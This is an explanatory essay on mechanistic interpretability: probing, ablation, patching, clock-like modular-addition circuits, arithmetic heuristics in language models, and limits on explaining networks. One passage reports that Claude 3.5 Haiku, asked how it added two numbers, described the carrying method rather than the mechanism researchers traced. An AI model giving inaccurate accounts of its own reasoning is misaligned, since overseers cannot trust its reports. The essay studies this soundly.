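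A narrower claim can be tested with far fewer changed conditions. If a researcher already knows that one of the two diseases causes the other, they can learn which direction a reliable doctor's choices assume by preventing X and seeing whether the doctor withholds the drug. But the two models must recommend different choices after the change. Suppose the drug gave patients with Y 9 points of benefit and did 1 point of harm to the others. Its average benefit would be positive whether 20% or 50% of patients had Y, so the doctor would give it under either model. Correct decisions about that drug, however many, would not show which direction the doctor assumed.

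Detours are a useful test for the taxi networks because they force a network off the routes in its training data, and replacing 1% of the turns was enough to distinguish the random-walk network from the other two. Newton's law and a method for continuing ellipses give the same predictions for solar systems with a single sun, but different ones when a second star passes through, because the planets then leave their ellipses while still obeying Newton's law. If a network trained only on undisturbed orbits correctly predicted the new paths for passing stars of many masses and distances, a method for continuing ellipses could not explain its success.

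## What inspecting a network's internals adds

A researcher can record every number that a trained network computes while answering a question, and can overwrite any of them. This can distinguish mechanisms that give identical answers. Of the two adding machines described earlier, one stores 47 as 47 and the other stores it doubled, as 94, but both print 132 for 47 + 85. Adding 2 to the stored number makes the first machine print 134 and the second print 133.

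### Reading a quantity and changing it

To test a hypothesis about a network's mechanism, a researcher first picks a quantity that the mechanism should compute before reaching its answer, such as the carry in a sum. The researcher then finds where the network's internal activity encodes that quantity, often by training a small program called a probe to read it. Finally, the researcher changes that activity and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

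The last step is necessary because a network can contain information it doesn't use. Two common ways to change the activity are ablation and patching. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value. Patching replaces that contribution with activity recorded while the network was answering a different question.

Patching can be the more informative of the two. If a network adds by columns, moving the "no carry" signal from 23 + 34 into 47 + 85 should change the answer from 132 to 122. Few hypotheses predict that specific error, while many predict that damaging an important component will produce wrong answers.

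### Addition on a circle

The most complete results come from small networks trained on modular addition, which works like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1 because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds numbers from 0 to 112, returning to 0 when the count reaches 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right.

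The network gives each number a position on a circle and adds the angles. It represents an angle by its cosine and sine, so it combines two angles, x and y, using the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On a clock face with 12 at 0°, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The cosines are 0.5 and 0, and the sines are −0.87 and 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1.

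The network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the computed position. If the 113 numbers were in order around a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998, which is almost a tie. The network widens this gap by using five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

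Nanda and colleagues checked this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five circles' contributions to the output made the network's predictions much worse. Removing everything except those five contributions cut its error score by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with formulas built from sines and cosines, and the network's accuracy stayed the same.

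Of the five candidate mechanisms, this strongly supports rule execution of a nearly exact kind, because the network applies one operation to every pair. But the rule works only for the 113 numbers whose positions the network has learned, since it has no procedure for placing others.

A low test score can be misleading, as it was for the same network. The network memorised the answers in its first 1,400 passes through the training data. The circular mechanism formed over the next 8,000 passes, but performance on new pairs hardly changed until later, when it improved suddenly as training removed the memorised answers. A tester who looked only at the scores during those 8,000 passes would have wrongly concluded that the network was only memorising.

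In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change in design can lead a network to learn a different method. The identities above require multiplying one input by another, which a transformer's attention mechanism can do. When they made attention constant, the network instead took the point halfway between the two numbers' positions. The table shows this "Pizza" method for four sums that all equal 1 on a clock.

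| Sum | Positions | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | 0° and 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | 330° and 60° | 15° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 6 + 7 | 180° and 210° | 195° | 0.97 |

All four midpoints lie on one line through the centre, because 195° is directly opposite 15°. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can identify the answer by finding the nearest line. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is always the centre, whatever their sum. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings. In a version that added numbers from 0 to 58, it got 32.8% of the sums right when the researchers left it one circle and 91.4% with three.

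The final answers of a well-trained network don't show whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza method, but the gap between its score for the right answer and its scores for the others can. With the Pizza method, this gap should be smaller when the midpoint is near the centre. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

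Each method applies one operation to any pair of numbers, so both execute a rule. Whether they count as different may depend on how detailed the description is, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues for a single abstract algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found trigonometry in a very different kind of network, an image generator that had learned to add pictures of numbers.

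A researcher can also miss a rule by using the wrong tool, so finding no rule is weak evidence that none exists. Earlier analyses of networks trained on modular multiplication had found no simple structure. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), those analyses looked for patterns suited to addition, and the structure appears once the numbers are rearranged by their logarithms. For example, when numbers are replaced by their remainders after division by 7, 3² (9) becomes 2 and 3³ (27) becomes 6. Multiplying 2 by 6 gives 12, which becomes 5. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵ (243), which also becomes 5. A network can therefore multiply by adding exponents around a circle.

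### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text along with everything else, and most evidence so far suggests that they add differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J, on questions such as "226 − 68 =".

They first used patching, recording the model's activity on another question, such as "21 + 17 =", then inserting one component's activity into the calculation of 226 − 68 and measuring how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38. Repeating this across components gave them a circuit, a part of the network that accounts for its behaviour on a task. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activity, the model kept 96% of its preference for correct answers by their measure. Within each of the later layers, about 200 neurons,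 or 1.5%, were enough.

Most of those neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the probability of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even or when a result had a particular remainder. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the important neurons by such patterns. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on questions with that pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and accuracy on other questions fell less.

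These results support the patchwork of heuristics. They count against a lookup table, because each neuron contributes to many answers, and against column addition, because the researchers found no such procedure. Slightly more heuristic neurons applied to the questions the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the right answer a little less support. The researchers had thought that the model might instead make mistakes on questions that too few heuristics covered.

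The study also has limits that affect how broadly the claim in its title applies. The models received each number up to a certain size as a single token, which makes a digit-by-digit method harder to learn. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that process one digit at a time might work differently. They also chose the categories of heuristics themselves, and counted a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped enough with the expected pattern.

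In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a simpler division of labour in the company's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model computed 36 + 59 along parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the answer, another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, and only 95 fits both. This is again a patchwork, though the path for the last digit is a small lookup table that works for numbers of any size. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, which matches what people write about addition but not the mechanism the researchers had traced.

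Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes a language model that seems closer to the small networks. To add 6 and 8, the model does several modular sums in parallel on circles of different sizes. On a circle of 5, for example, it adds 1 and 3 to get 4. The circles of 2, 5 and 10 in Goodfire's example determine only the last digit, so they can't distinguish 14 from 4 or 24, and the model must determine the number's size some other way. Goodfire tested the circles by amplifying them to many times their natural strength. This shows they can influence the answer, but it is less convincing than a change within the normal range.

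The circles may be compatible with the heuristics. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 4 looks like a separate heuristic when examined alone, but ten such neurons, one for each last digit, could together mark the positions on a circle. If so, the studies disagree partly because one examined single neurons and the other examined groups of them. Nikankin and colleagues accept that circular features are part of the mechanism, but not all of it. The studies used different models and questions, so this reconciliation is still a guess.

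### Components that handle variables

Language models can do well on small sums without an abstract rule, so addition may be a poor place to look for one. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked at patterns of invented words instead. A model might see "dax wif dax" and "lug fep lug", and then have to complete "zup kiki" with "zup", because the third word repeats the first.

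In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, researchers identified three groups of attention heads, the components that move information between words. Heads in the early layers replace each word with something like a variable that marks its role in the pattern. Heads in the middle layers predict which variable comes next. Later heads look up the word the variable stands for in the current example and output it.

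Patching can test whether activity in a network encodes a particular word or a variable, which is the role that word fills. Suppose a researcher takes activity from a prompt whose answer is "the first word, dax" and inserts it into a prompt that contains "zup kiki". The model should then lean towards "dax" if the activity encodes the word, and towards "zup" if it encodes the role. Yang and colleagues found heads that encoded the role, and disabling the heads they had identified made the model worse at the task. This is the best evidence described here that a large language model executes rules, because it shows the model operating on variables whose values it has never seen.

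The mechanism does not make the model a general reasoner, because a model can handle one task symbolically and another with a patchwork of methods. The rules in these tasks mostly concern which items are the same, and a head that can copy "the first word" can't necessarily add or compare. In the tests by Barman and colleagues, a Llama model of the same size usually wrote the right formula but could rarely apply it to large numbers. Familiar content also influences how language models handle logical arguments, which suggests that they don't cleanly separate form from content.

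### Predicting what a network will do on new inputs

In all these studies, the researchers explained answers they could already observe. Because the dispute is about unfamiliar cases, a stricter test is to predict a network's behaviour on them from its internal activity on familiar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) attempted this with hundreds of small transformers in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*

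Researchers trained 270 neural networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules gave the correct answer for every training string. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. The rules disagree about strings such as "())(", which has two of each but closes a bracket before opening it. The networks were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training. Where the rules disagreed, some networks followed the counting rule, some came close to the nesting rule, and others did something else.

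Li and colleagues then looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, tracked the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. But about a third of the networks that rejected most of the new strings had no such head.

A second experiment used 79 networks that turned statements into questions. The correct question for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" is "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a network that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always the right one to move. Networks with an attention head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences were more likely to move the right auxiliary in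 new sentences. Based on the reported figures, about 76% of networks with such a head moved the right one more than half the time, compared with about 40% of those without one.

Flattening those heads' attention, so that they no longer picked out the main auxiliary, changed accuracy on the new sentences by less than one percentage point. Among the bracket networks, flattening attention weakened the nesting rule in those with one type of head and strengthened it in those with another, although both types were associated with the rule. Li and colleagues conclude that a pattern can indicate which rule a network follows without helping the network carry it out.

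That is reasonable, but they also raise another possible explanation for why ablation changed nothing. A network may have backup components that take over when a researcher disables the first ones. In that case, the head might normally contribute to the network's output.

For bracket networks trained with familiar settings, the number of layers and a few other settings predicted the rule better than the heads did. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the settings scored 0.95 and the heads 0.85. For combinations of settings absent from the data used to make the predictions, the scores fell to 0.54 for the settings and 0.73 for the heads. Looking inside a network therefore helps most when there is no record of similar networks to go by.

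Eighteen one-layer networks judged the new strings by their first bracket alone, accepting any that began with an opening bracket. They can't have judged familiar strings that way, because the shortcut gets about a quarter of those wrong. A complete account of how these networks handled their training data could therefore have missed how they judged the new strings. The same caution applies to the heuristics in Llama and GPT-J, because Nikankin and colleagues studied them only within the range of numbers that the models handle as single tokens.

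### A representation equivalent to the process

Some researchers think the form of a network's internal representation determines whether it can generalise. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) propose that a model generalises beyond its training data only if it uses a representation "structurally equivalent" to the process that generated the data. The representation's parts and operations must correspond to those of the process and preserve its relations on every permitted input. For example, rotation is structurally equivalent to modular addition because turning by a and then by b always has the same effect as turning by a + b.

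Their simplest example is a network that computes a function made of straight segments, as many networks do. Trained on x² for x from −3 to 3, it can follow the curve closely by joining many short segments. Outside that range it continues the last segment, which has a slope of about 6, so for x = 6 it gives about 27 instead of 36. The same network can learn the absolute value of x and extend it indefinitely, because that function consists of two straight lines. Rocha and colleagues therefore require that the network can represent the process and that the training data identify the right function among those the network can represent.

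The example explains a real kind of failure, and it fits the circular networks. But as a general criterion for generalisation, the proposal is close to true by definition. Rocha and colleagues say that a counterexample would have to agree exactly on an adversarially chosen test, so a model that is right on 99.9% of new cases does not refute them. The criterion can therefore explain why an approximation has no guarantee far from its training data, but it can't be used to predict how reliable a particular approximation will be.

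One of their experiments used the function sin(x² + y²). Given points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the centre and a list of mathematical operations, a search program recovered the formula. Because a sine wave repeats, the formula implies that 56.3% of the test points at distances of 2.2 to 4 have the same values as points inside the training range. A group of neural networks got those points badly wrong. Those points were also farther from the training data, on average, than the remaining 43.7%, so a warning system based on distance would have tended to flag them more strongly, even though their values match values inside the training range.

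This is a good demonstration that distance does not always determine difficulty. But Rocha and colleagues go too far when they say that the exact model can certify those answers. The training points covered only 61% of one cycle of the wave, so the data included no repetition. A function that matches the sine over that range and then flattens out would fit the data just as well, as quus fits a record of small sums. The program selected the sine because the researchers had put it on the list. Without it, the program returned a wrong formula, although the poor fit was some warning.

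### Several explanations for one network

Inspecting a network's internals rules out some explanations of its behaviour but can still leave more than one. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks that were trained on simple logical functions and were small enough to search exhaustively. They found that different circuits in one network could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations that passed the standard checks.

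Inspecting a network's internals can support more than one explanation of how it works. The simplest example is a network with two parts that can each produce the right answer alone. If a researcher keeps only one of them, the network still works, so whichever part is kept looks like the mechanism. A single circuit can also have conflicting interpretations. One that detects when exactly one of two inputs is on might be checking for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These procedures have different intermediate steps, and a researcher who can choose what each neuron's activity stands for may find both.

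Researchers use mappings to match a network's activity to the steps of an algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a mapping can match any algorithm to any network if it is allowed to be arbitrarily complicated. They achieved a perfect match on a language task even with language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task.

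A complicated mapping can do the computation itself. Suppose a network stores 47 and 85 without adding them. A mapping that adds the two numbers will make 132 appear to be in the network's activity, and one that multiplies them will do the same for 3,995. Random networks also preserve a good deal of information about their inputs, so a flexible mapping can compute such results from their activity too.

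Researchers usually respond by allowing only simple mappings, such as weighted sums of the activity. They can also try the same mapping on a random network, where a match would show that the mapping is too powerful. Both precautions help, but there is no agreed limit on how complex a mapping can be. In the modular-addition network, weighted sums can recover the cosine and sine of an angle, but they can't turn those two values into the number itself. A researcher who searched for the number using only weighted sums could have concluded that the network didn't represent it.

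Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation of a network if the one they have predicts the network's behaviour and lets them control it. On this view, the best check is to predict failures before looking for them. Li and colleagues cite two examples. In one, researchers studied how a model counts and used its attention patterns to design a "visual illusion" that would mislead it. In the other, internal features that played a causal role on familiar inputs predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs better than features that did not.

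Advance predictions could also test the account of addition in Claude. If one path supplies the last digit and another supplies the rough size, a bad size estimate should produce answers wrong by exactly ten in either direction, such as 85 or 105 for 36 + 59. A column adder that sometimes drops the carry would give 85 but not 105. Shifting the activity on the rough-size path upwards should produce 105 without changing the final 5.
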